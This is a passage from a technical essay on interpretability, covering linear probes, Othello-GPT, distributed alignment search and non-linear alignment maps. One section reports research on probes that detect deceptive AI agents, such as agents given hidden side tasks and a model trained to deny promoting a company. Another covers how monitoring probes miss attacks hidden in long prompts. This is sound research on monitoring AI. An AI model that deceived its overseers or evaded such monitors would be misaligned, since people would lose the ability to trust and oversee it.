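But their argument also shows why information is the wrong quantity for studying a network. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activation vectors, so the sentence could in principle be recovered from its activations. They therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. The same is true of any layer that preserves its input, however little the network has computed by then. Such layers differ in how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that earlier researchers may have meant ease of extraction, and urged researchers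 to define it rigorously in future work.

The linear representation hypothesis concerns information that a weighted sum can extract, so a linear probe is the right tool for testing it, not an arbitrarily weakened one. If the probe fails, though, the information may still be in the activations in another form.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known dispute over probes concerns a network trained to predict Othello moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the sequence of squares played, and it learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of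 the time, compared with 93% before training. When the training data excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the network still made almost no errors on those games, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network tracks the board. They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% error of linear probes on an untrained network. MLP probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but still about 26% of the time on an untrained network. That comparison seemed to rule out that the MLPs were computing the board state themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

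Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Instead of black and white, their probes predicted "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. These are their accuracies in percent, with layers numbered from 0:

| Probe and labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
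|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| MLP, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

With the new labels, linear probes beat the MLPs at every layer.

A simplified version with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let the second be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is:

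| To move | Disc | Activation vector | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | (1, 1) | Black |
| Black | Yours | (−1, 1) | White |
| White | Mine | (1, −1) | White |
| White | Yours | (−1, −1) | Black |

A linear probe for "mine" needs only the first coordinate, but no linear probe can get the colour right in all four cases. If one could, its score would be positive for black and negative for white. The two black points are opposites, so their weighted sums cancel and their scores add up to twice the constant b, which must therefore be positive. The two white points are also opposites, so b would have to be negative too, which is impossible. This pattern is called XOR, or "exclusive or". A straight line can get at most three of the four points right, and a probe trained in the usual way does worse. The four points push its weights equally in opposite directions, so the weights end up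 at zero and the probe does no better than chance.

The measured accuracies fit this account. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues found.

An MLP probe needs only two ReLU neurons to recover the colour. One computes the sum of the coordinates and the other computes minus that sum, with negative results set to zero. Their outputs add up to 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. In this simplified version, the network stores two linear features and the MLP combines them into a third. The comparison with an untrained network couldn't detect that the MLP does this, because an untrained network does not represent which discs are "mine", so the MLP has nothing to combine.

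As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, the new labels are natural in hindsight because a move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent. With these labels, the network can use one rule for both players. The paper also reproduced the high accuracies and found that a linear probe worked even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

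Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. They added the "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream at every layer, to turn the opponent's disc there into the player's own. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Li and colleagues' method, which repeatedly adjusted the activations until an MLP probe's output matched the altered board, resulted in an average of 0.12 errors.

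### Can relabelling always rescue the hypothesis?

If a new set of labels can turn a failure into a success, the hypothesis may be impossible to refute. Nanda and colleagues raise this problem with an example from physics. A network that computes gravity might have a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron would encode distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses squared distance. They write that which of the two is the real feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

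Taken to the extreme, redefining a feature to make it linearly accessible is uninformative, because any direction in activation space assigns a number to every input, and a researcher can always call that number a feature. In the code that stores two letters in one number, the second letter isn't linearly accessible, but "the first letter plus a tenth of the second" is perfectly accessible.

The relabelling in Othello was better motivated than that. The rules of the game give a reason to expect it, and it made testable predictions. Adding the "mine" direction changed the predicted moves as expected. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the player's own moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. The label "the first letter plus a tenth of the second" has no such support. A network that has to repeat the letters must at some point produce the second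 letter by itself, and the new label doesn't explain how it does so.

Lee and colleagues want researchers to name a feature before testing whether a network represents it linearly. By that rule, both findings about Othello-GPT are correct, because the network represents "mine" and "yours" linearly but not black and white. Tests can still refute the linearity hypothesis for each named feature. But a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a network relies on a non-linear code, because the network may be using a related linear feature that nobody has thought to test.

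### Probes that detect deception

Many recent probes are meant to monitor AI systems rather than to explain them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier results in which linear probes trained on examples of honest and deceptive instructions detected deception in new situations with an AUROC of 0.96–0.999. But the paper also found that probes for the true answer, when trained only on contexts where the model complied, had an AUROC near 0 in contexts where it deceived. That is much worse than guessing, because it means the probe ranks almost every pair of examples the wrong way round.

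The reason is that when a model is honest, the true answer and the answer it gives are always the same. Suppose one coordinate of the activation vector holds the true answer and another holds the answer the model is about to give. The two always match in training data from honest contexts, so a probe may learn to read the second. That probe will be right whenever the model is honest but wrong whenever it lies. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer. The truth was therefore linearly accessible there, but the first probes had learned a different feature that matched it perfectly in training.

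In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 examples from 28 sources, half of them containing statements that the model had reason to know were false. They then tested the probes on AI agents, some of which had been told to pursue a hidden side task. After each of an agent's actions, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and used the probe to check whether "No" was a lie. On the larger models, linear probes usually came within 0.05 AUROC of three more complicated kinds of probe. The exception was Kimi K3, where linear probes scored 0.89, MLP probes scored 0.94, and two designs that combine many tokens and layers scored 0.98.

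Only the MLP probes' advantage of 0.05 over the linear probes bears on linearity. Both used the same activation vectors, so the difference suggests that some of the signal in Kimi K3 was not linearly accessible. The best two designs also used more activations, which could explain the rest of the gap.

Even an accurate probe can give results that are hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. At a threshold with a 2% false alarm rate, their most complex probe caught 94% of these denials. The model gave similar denials when free-tier customers asked, but the probe flagged only 2% of them. The model had learned to behave normally with these customers, so its denials to them may not have been lies. The probe's output can't settle whether they were, because the disagreement is over how to label them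 correctly.

### Probes in deployed systems

Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026), and their results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check each request. The most accurate system used a probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain ones, which were about 8% of the total.

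The simplest probe in their comparison applied the same linear weights to every token and averaged the results. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts, which resembled its training data, but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Averaging explains much of the difference. If a harmful request takes up 1,000 tokens, each scoring 5, and the other 899,000 tokens score 0, the average score is less than 0.006.

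Combining the token scores differently shows that the linear weights still detected the signal. Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe with averaging but, when using it, took the highest running average over recent tokens. This probe missed only 1.7% of the long attacks. However, its false alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 14%, and it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

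Non-linear probes also missed long attacks. An attention probe, which passes each activation vector through a small MLP and learns which tokens to weight most, missed 88% of them. Training it on long prompts reduced this to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests has a similar design but takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks after training only on short prompts. Since this probe contains an MLP, its success isn't evidence that the feature is linear. The failures aren't evidence against linearity either, because they had more to do with how the probes combined tokens and what data they were trained on.

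*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a more powerful probe may not help with unfamiliar inputs. If a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that is as hard to predict as a cryptographic code, an MLP probe can memorise the training examples but can't do better than guessing on new ones. This is a worst case, and according to the paper, MLPs may do better than linear probes when triggers are simpler.

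### Do non-linear probes do better?

In most recent comparisons, MLP probes don't beat linear ones. We would expect them to do so regularly if networks often stored features in forms that a weighted sum can't read. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) compared the two kinds of probe 48 times on a model that controls robots. The linear probe was significantly better in 13 comparisons and the MLP in none. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) used both kinds to detect false statements by language models, and their scores were within 0.002 of each other in all nine conditions.

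Some MLPs did much worse than linear probes. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested three language models in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. Using an MLP instead of a linear probe raised AUROC by at most 0.03 and lowered it by as much as 0.19. Linear probes also did better on average in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which tested whether probes can detect that an AI agent has read text containing hidden instructions.

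These losses show that the comparison isn't a clean test of linearity. An MLP can compute everything a linear probe can, so when it does worse, the cause must be its training. The amount of data probably matters, judging by *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which probed language models for students' misconceptions. With 565 examples, the MLP did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, though by no more than 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study with a few hundred examples could easily miss an advantage that small.

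Poor training can also make a feature look less linear than it is. On a set of standard text-classification tasks, the linear probe of Kramár and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.814, while their attention probes reached 0.975. But an earlier team had reached 0.944 on the same tasks with logistic regression, which is also linear. Kramár and colleagues attributed their linear probe's lower score to training settings they had chosen for much larger probes. Most of the attention probes' apparent advantage therefore came from poor training of the linear probe, and the rest could come from reading every token.

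*PoolBench* (2026) found that the concepts hardest for linear probes, mostly syntactic ones, were about as hard for MLPs, with both close to chance. The encoding may be too complicated for either kind of probe, but it's also possible that the models don't represent these concepts at the places tested, or that the labels don't match the features the models use, as in Othello.

In some cases, a non-linear probe finds more. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examined 72 combinations of a model and a task. In 62, the answer was readable with the model's own unembedding or a tuned version of it. In five others, only an MLP probe could recover the answer, and in the last five no method could. The paper treats the five cases that needed an MLP probe as non-linear encodings. But the unembedding reads a fixed set of directions, and neither version of it is a linear probe trained for the task, so such a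 probe might have recovered the answer in some of those cases.

The features that researchers have chosen to probe are mostly linearly accessible, and where MLP probes do better, the gain is usually small. This is good evidence about those features but weaker evidence about features in general, because researchers mostly probe well-known concepts.

### What an accurate probe leaves open

If a linear probe is accurate on new inputs and does much worse on a control task, the activations contain the feature, or something that closely tracks it, in a form that is easy to read. The rest of the representation may still be nonlinear. Even 99% accuracy shows only that the probe can read one feature from certain directions, not what else those directions carry. In the two-letter code, for example, a linear probe that reads the first letter perfectly doesn't reveal that the same number also holds a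 second letter.

Probe accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the feature, since later layers may ignore it. Othello-GPT shows a milder version of this problem. Late in the game, it often predicts the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly, so those early predictions can't come from the complete board. Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the board representation in such positions, the final predictions still changed as expected, so the network was using that representation for something.

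Deleting a direction doesn't reliably show whether the network uses a feature either. The output may stay the same because the network holds a second copy of the feature elsewhere, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) says in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". Adding a direction, as in the Othello experiments, can produce activation vectors that no real input would. Interchange interventions partly avoid this by replacing part of a network's state with the value it takes on another real input.

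## Distributed alignment search: testing whether the network uses a subspace

An interchange intervention runs a network on two inputs, a base and a source. While the network processes the base, the researcher replaces part of its state with the values that part had when the network processed the source. The remaining layers then compute the output. Suppose the base is "The capital of France is" and the source is "The capital of Japan is". If the network now answers "Tokyo", the replaced part carries enough information about the country to determine the answer.

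The result is informative only if the replaced part is small, because replacing every activation vector in a layer always produces the source's output, wherever in the layer the network stores the country. Early experiments replaced groups of neurons. But if a network stores the country along a direction, that direction will usually involve many neurons, which also help to store other things.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a two-neuron network that computes "p and q". If p is true, the network adds (0.94, 0.34) to the neurons, and if q is true, it adds (−0.34, 0.94). It outputs "true" if the two neurons sum to more than 1.8. The output is always correct, because the sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise.

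Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron holds p. The base has only q true, which gives (−0.34, 0.94), and the source has both true, which gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first value with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94). These sum to 1.54, so the network answers "false", although p and q should now both be true. The guess fails because each input affects both neurons. If the researcher first rotates the coordinates by 20 degrees, one new coordinate equals p and the other equals q, and the same experiment succeeds.

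### How the method works

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in this paper, learns such a rotation from data. It starts from a guess about how the network solves its task, written as an algorithm with named intermediate variables. The procedure is then:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
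2. Run the network on a base and a source input and record the activation vectors h_b and h_s.
3. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix R, which expresses them in new coordinates.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
5. Rotate the result back and let the network compute its output.
6. Run the algorithm on the base input with the chosen variable set to its value on the source input. This gives the output that the network should produce.
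7. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to that prediction, and repeat with other pairs of inputs. The network and the algorithm stay fixed.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to

h′ = Rᵀ[(I − Π)Rh_b + ΠRh_s].

The matrix Π keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, I − Π does the opposite, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation.

For example, let the variable lie along (1, 1)/√2, with h_b = (3, 1) and h_s = (0, 2). In coordinates along (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, the base becomes (2.83, −1.41) and the source (1.41, 1.41). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1.41, −1.41), and rotating back gives h′ = (2, 0). The intervention changes the sum of the base vector's two entries from 4 to 2, the same as the source's, and leaves their difference at 2.

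The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The method's definition allows any invertible function in place of R, but Geiger and colleagues used rotations, partly because they are easier to compute. This choice makes DAS assume linearity, because it can then find a variable only if some linear subspace holds it.

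### The equality experiment

Their first test used a small network that receives four objects and decides whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. For example, the base could be (A, B, C, C), for which the answer is "false", and the source could be (D, D, E, F). Setting the base's variable for the left pair to its value in the source should change the answer to "true", because both pairs then count as matching.

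The network had three layers and solved the task perfectly. These are the IIAs for a version with 16 neurons per layer and an eight-dimensional intervention, alongside the results for individual neurons. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Variable and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Both equality relations, best group of neighbouring neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
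| Both equality relations, neurons closest to the DAS solution | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

In the first layer, a rotation isolates the two relations perfectly, while groups of neurons isolate them poorly. The search over neurons covered only neighbouring ones and missed the alignment that scored 0.73, but even that is far from 1. The last row serves as a control. DAS couldn't make the network behave as if a subspace held the identity of the first object, so the method doesn't succeed with every variable.

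The low scores in the later layers are harder to interpret, because the network may already have merged the two relations into its answer, or it may represent them in a form that no rotation can separate. The scores are the best of three training runs, measured on the training data, so they are somewhat inflated.

As another control, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks, which were right only half the time. DAS couldn't raise IIA when these networks were small. But when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, IIA rose, because a large space of random directions contains some that happen to control the output. An IIA from a very wide layer is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with the IIA from an untrained network.

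### What a subspace can hold

In a second experiment, they trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a car. The algorithm had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. At layer 9, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 with 256 dimensions for each variable.

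Geiger and colleagues applied a second rotation within the subspace for the word relation. The subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words also changes their relation, which is why the first analysis looked perfect. When they tried the same split on the equality network, IIA stayed at 0.50–0.51, so this network had computed an abstract relation.

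DAS therefore tests a different kind of linearity from a linear probe. The variable must lie in a linear subspace, but its value can depend on the coordinates within that subspace in any way, including an XOR that no linear probe can read. When k is larger than 1, a perfect IIA is therefore little evidence about the shape of the representation. For example, swapping a two-dimensional subspace between two inputs could transfer the day of the week perfectly whether the seven days formed a circle or were scattered over the plane.

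### Comparison with other linear methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares several ways of dividing up an activation vector. One test uses multiple-choice questions. If the right answer is the fourth option in the base and the second in the source, swapping in the source's value of the position variable should make the model choose the letter of the base's second option.

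The baselines swap selected neurons, selected principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or selected features of a sparse autoencoder. A further baseline copies the entire vector. These are some of the IIAs for the language model Gemma-2 2B, in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
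|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, synthetic questions | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Letter of the answer, science questions | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Carried digit in addition | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

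DAS had the highest average for most variables. Copying the whole vector did badly on average because it also transfers everything the experiment is meant to leave unchanged. For the letter of the answer, though, copying the whole vector was perfect at the best layer, and neurons also did better than DAS.

DAS had an advantage in this comparison. Every method except whole-vector copying used the algorithm's predictions to choose which features to swap, but only DAS also used them to construct the features. Mueller and colleagues call its lead unsurprising and treat DAS as a ceiling for methods that construct features without this supervision. Its lead over neurons still suggests that directions across neurons isolate these variables better than neurons do, because the method for selecting neurons was also supervised.

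That supports only part of the linear representation hypothesis. Every method in the table builds the new activation vector by adding up directions, so the benchmark can show that some directions are better than others but not that directions are better than a non-linear format. For example, all the methods were at chance on the carried digit in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no such variable or may store it non-linearly, perhaps as an onion representation, and low scores from linear methods are consistent with either explanation.

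### Swaps through normally inactive pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can produce exactly the predicted output without changing the unit that normally carries the signal. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. An input x gives the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second affects the output but is always 0.

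Next we swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that mixes the first two units. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the swap produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The third unit hasn't changed, but the difference in the first unit has moved the second from 0 to 2, a value it never takes on real inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John met for lunch, John handed the menu to", where the answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found attention heads that record whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this record to pick the other name. The MLP layers seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction for the repeated name's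 position in the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP, and another in the residual stream after that layer.

The first figure in each cell below is the percentage by which a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A figure above 100% means the model on average preferred the wrong name, as the algorithm predicted. The figure in brackets is the IIA.

| What the swap replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
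|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only the part of that direction that later components read | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 of the MLP's dimensions have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the MLP direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect, as expected if it worked like the one in the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues even found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They concluded that such directions probably exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, whether or not the model uses that MLP for the task.

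The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. Makelov and colleagues restricted the swap to the part that later components read, which they took to be the subspace read by three of the heads that pick the name. This made little difference. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The earlier heads that record the name's position write to the residual-stream direction too. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend using DAS in the residual stream and checking the result against what is known about the mechanism.

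### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They objected, among other things, that the third unit of the toy network would also fail the test of removing the ignored dimensions, even though everyone agrees that this unit carries the signal. Removing those dimensions leaves only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of the unit's direction. They calculated that a swap along this part changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

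But that calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, whereas swapping a coordinate requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives (0, 0.89, 0.45) and an output of 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does rescale the vector and say that this strengthens their objection, but it removes it. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because the network has a single output and the part of each direction that affects it points the same way. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test can tell good directions from bad ones.

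Their more general point doesn't depend on this calculation. Activations naturally vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction that the network uses may lie partly in those dimensions. Makelov and colleagues also accept that if the toy network's coordinates are rotated, the "illusory" direction takes over the role of the genuine one. They consider this less of a problem in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with those of the residual stream.

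Wu and colleagues also argue that an IIA of 4.2% is a failure to find the variable, because the model solves the task more than 90% of the time. A change in the model's preference can be large in relative terms without changing any answer. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model loses about half its preference but still gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that several components often send a signal together, so a single one that removes half the preference is important, and three like it would change the answer.

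Makelov and colleagues reported similar directions for factual recall, such as one that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The reply is stronger here because the researchers trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. That test could support only the algorithm "return the source's answer", and the direction would probably fail on other facts.

The two teams' measurements agree closely. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, DAS reached about 70% IIA in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Requiring a high IIA would have ruled out the MLP direction, but it isn't a complete safeguard, because the swap in the three-unit network has a perfect IIA. Whether to call the effect an illusion or a latent pathway matters less than whether the network uses that pathway on ordinary inputs, which IIA doesn't measure.

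### Parts that do more than the whole

Even the residual-stream direction gave a puzzling result. Swapping it removed 140.7% of the model's preference, more than the 123.6% removed by swapping the entire residual stream, which contains that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that such excesses are common and explained why they occur.

Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the source and base states. Measure the output by the log-odds of the source's answer over the base's, and let w be its gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate of the state. For small changes, copying the whole state changes the output by w · Δ. Swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w · d)(d · Δ). The second factor is how far the swap moves the state along d, and the first is how much the output responds to that movement. For a complete set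 of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂, …, the effects add up to the effect of the whole:

(w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + … = w · Δ.

One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together move the output back.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along (1, 0), the direction in which the state changes. Swapping along (0.92, 0.38), which lies halfway between Δ and w, has an effect of 1.21, and swapping along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. The effect of 1.21 is larger because the swap also moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs, so it doesn't show that (0.92, 0.38) isolates the variable better. If w were (0, 1), copying the whole state would have no effect, but swapping along the new halfway direction would have an effect of 0.5. Makelov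 and colleagues described a pathway of this form.

If w is the same for all pairs of inputs, the largest effect that a single direction can have, as a multiple of the effect of the whole state, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between w and the average change in the state. An angle of 45° gives the 1.21 of the example. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

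### The effect of the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first studied the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input and so shows what the network itself does. DAS trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective, had a larger effect than copying the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of copying the whole state.

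Cross-entropy rewards a higher probability for the predicted answer even when the model is already more confident than it would be on the source input. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore changed only the objective, so that it penalised any departure from the effect of replacing the input. With the same initial directions, the effect of DAS then differed from that of replacing the input by a median of 3.0%. Different directions in the network can produce a range of effects, and the objective largely determines where in this range the effect of the learned direction falls.

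Another possible explanation is that the source differs from the base in a second feature that pushes the output in the opposite direction. Copying the whole state would transfer both features, while DAS might have separated them. The tasks test whether a verb agrees with its subject, and some of them did change the noun itself as well as its number (singular or plural). But when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the excess was about the same. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

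Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested the six smallest models earlier in the network, at individual positions in the text. DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. More than half of DAS's total excess over copying the whole state disappeared when they held the model's attention patterns fixed, so DAS often works by making later positions attend more to the altered state. Here too, training DAS to match the effect of copying the local state brought it close to that effect.

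The same problem affects benchmarks that rank methods by the size of their effects. In CausalGym, which compares methods on grammatical tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of copying the whole state. CausalGym also reports selectivity, the measure Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes. DAS has higher selectivity than copying the whole state only in the two smallest of nine models.

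IIA is less sensitive to the excess because it can't distinguish the two methods once both get every answer right, even if one pushes the output much further. But in about half of the 1,103 cases where DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state, it also had a significantly higher IIA. Some of what looks like accurate localisation may therefore come from the training objective.

The formulas are approximations, and they predict the excess less well inside the network than at the output. The measurements inside the network also mainly cover small models and one-dimensional subspaces. Copying the whole state at only some positions can also produce an excess, because it mixes copied states with states from the base input. At two layers of Pythia-410m, copying the states of an adjective and a verb changed the output by about 20% more than replacing the entire input did. So neither an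 excess nor an effect of the right size settles whether a direction is right.

### From control to the network's own encoding

A high IIA on new inputs is strong evidence that overwriting a flat subspace is enough to control a variable, at least for inputs like those tested. A probe can't show this, because it doesn't test whether changing the subspace changes the output. The subspace also gives engineers a linear way to control the model, which may be all they need. But the network may encode the variable somewhere else, or overwriting the subspace may change something that later layers use to calculate the variable.

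To show that the subspace is the network's own encoding, researchers would also need to compare the swap with copying the whole state at the same place. If copying the whole state has little effect, the swap's success is poor evidence that the network uses that place. They would then need to identify the earlier components that write the variable to the subspace and the later ones that read it, as Makelov and colleagues did in the residual stream. A second rotation can test whether the subspace splits into simpler variables, like the two words in BERT. Repeating the search in an untrained network of the same size would show how much DAS can achieve without learned structure.

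Even if a subspace passed all these tests, the network might not store its other variables in the same way. DAS can find only subspaces that a rotation can isolate, so a low IIA could mean either that the proposed variable is missing or that the rotation is too restrictive. Non-linear alignment maps would loosen this restriction, but a more flexible map can itself compute more of what it is meant to find in the network, as an MLP probe can.

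## What happens when the alignment map may be non-linear

DAS uses a rotation as its alignment map, but an alignment map can be any invertible function, and some encodings need more than a rotation. In the two-letter code, AB is 0.9 and BA is −0.9, and no rotation can separate the two letters. A non-linear map can separate them if the layer has a spare coordinate that is always 0. The map first adds the sign of the first coordinate to the second, which turns (0.9, 0) into (0.9, 1). It then subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives (−0.1, 1). The second coordinate now holds the first letter, and the first coordinate holds the second letter. With AB as the base and BA as the source, replacing the base's second coordinate with the source's gives (−0.1, −1). Undoing the two steps gives (−1.1, 0), which is the code for BB, the correct result because the first letter comes from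 BA and the second from AB.

A reversible network, or RevNet, chains together many steps of this kind. Each step adds to one half of the vector an amount that depends only on the other half, so recomputing that amount and subtracting it undoes the step. The amount can come from an arbitrarily complicated neural network.

But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, any network that solves a task can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for that task, with an IIA of 100%. The dilemma is that linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps will find any variable, whether or not the network uses it.

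### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts, which are finite strings of tokens, and for digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights have this property with probability 1, ignoring rounding errors.
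3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation vector makes the remaining layers give that answer. This can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, where some tokens may be unable to get the highest score whatever the final vector is, but such cases seem to be rare.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. It needs a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the order in which the algorithm computes them, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
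5. The network solves the task. Otherwise it would disagree with the algorithm even without any intervention.

The argument relies heavily on the second assumption. Pimentel and colleagues also use it to argue that a layer contains as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

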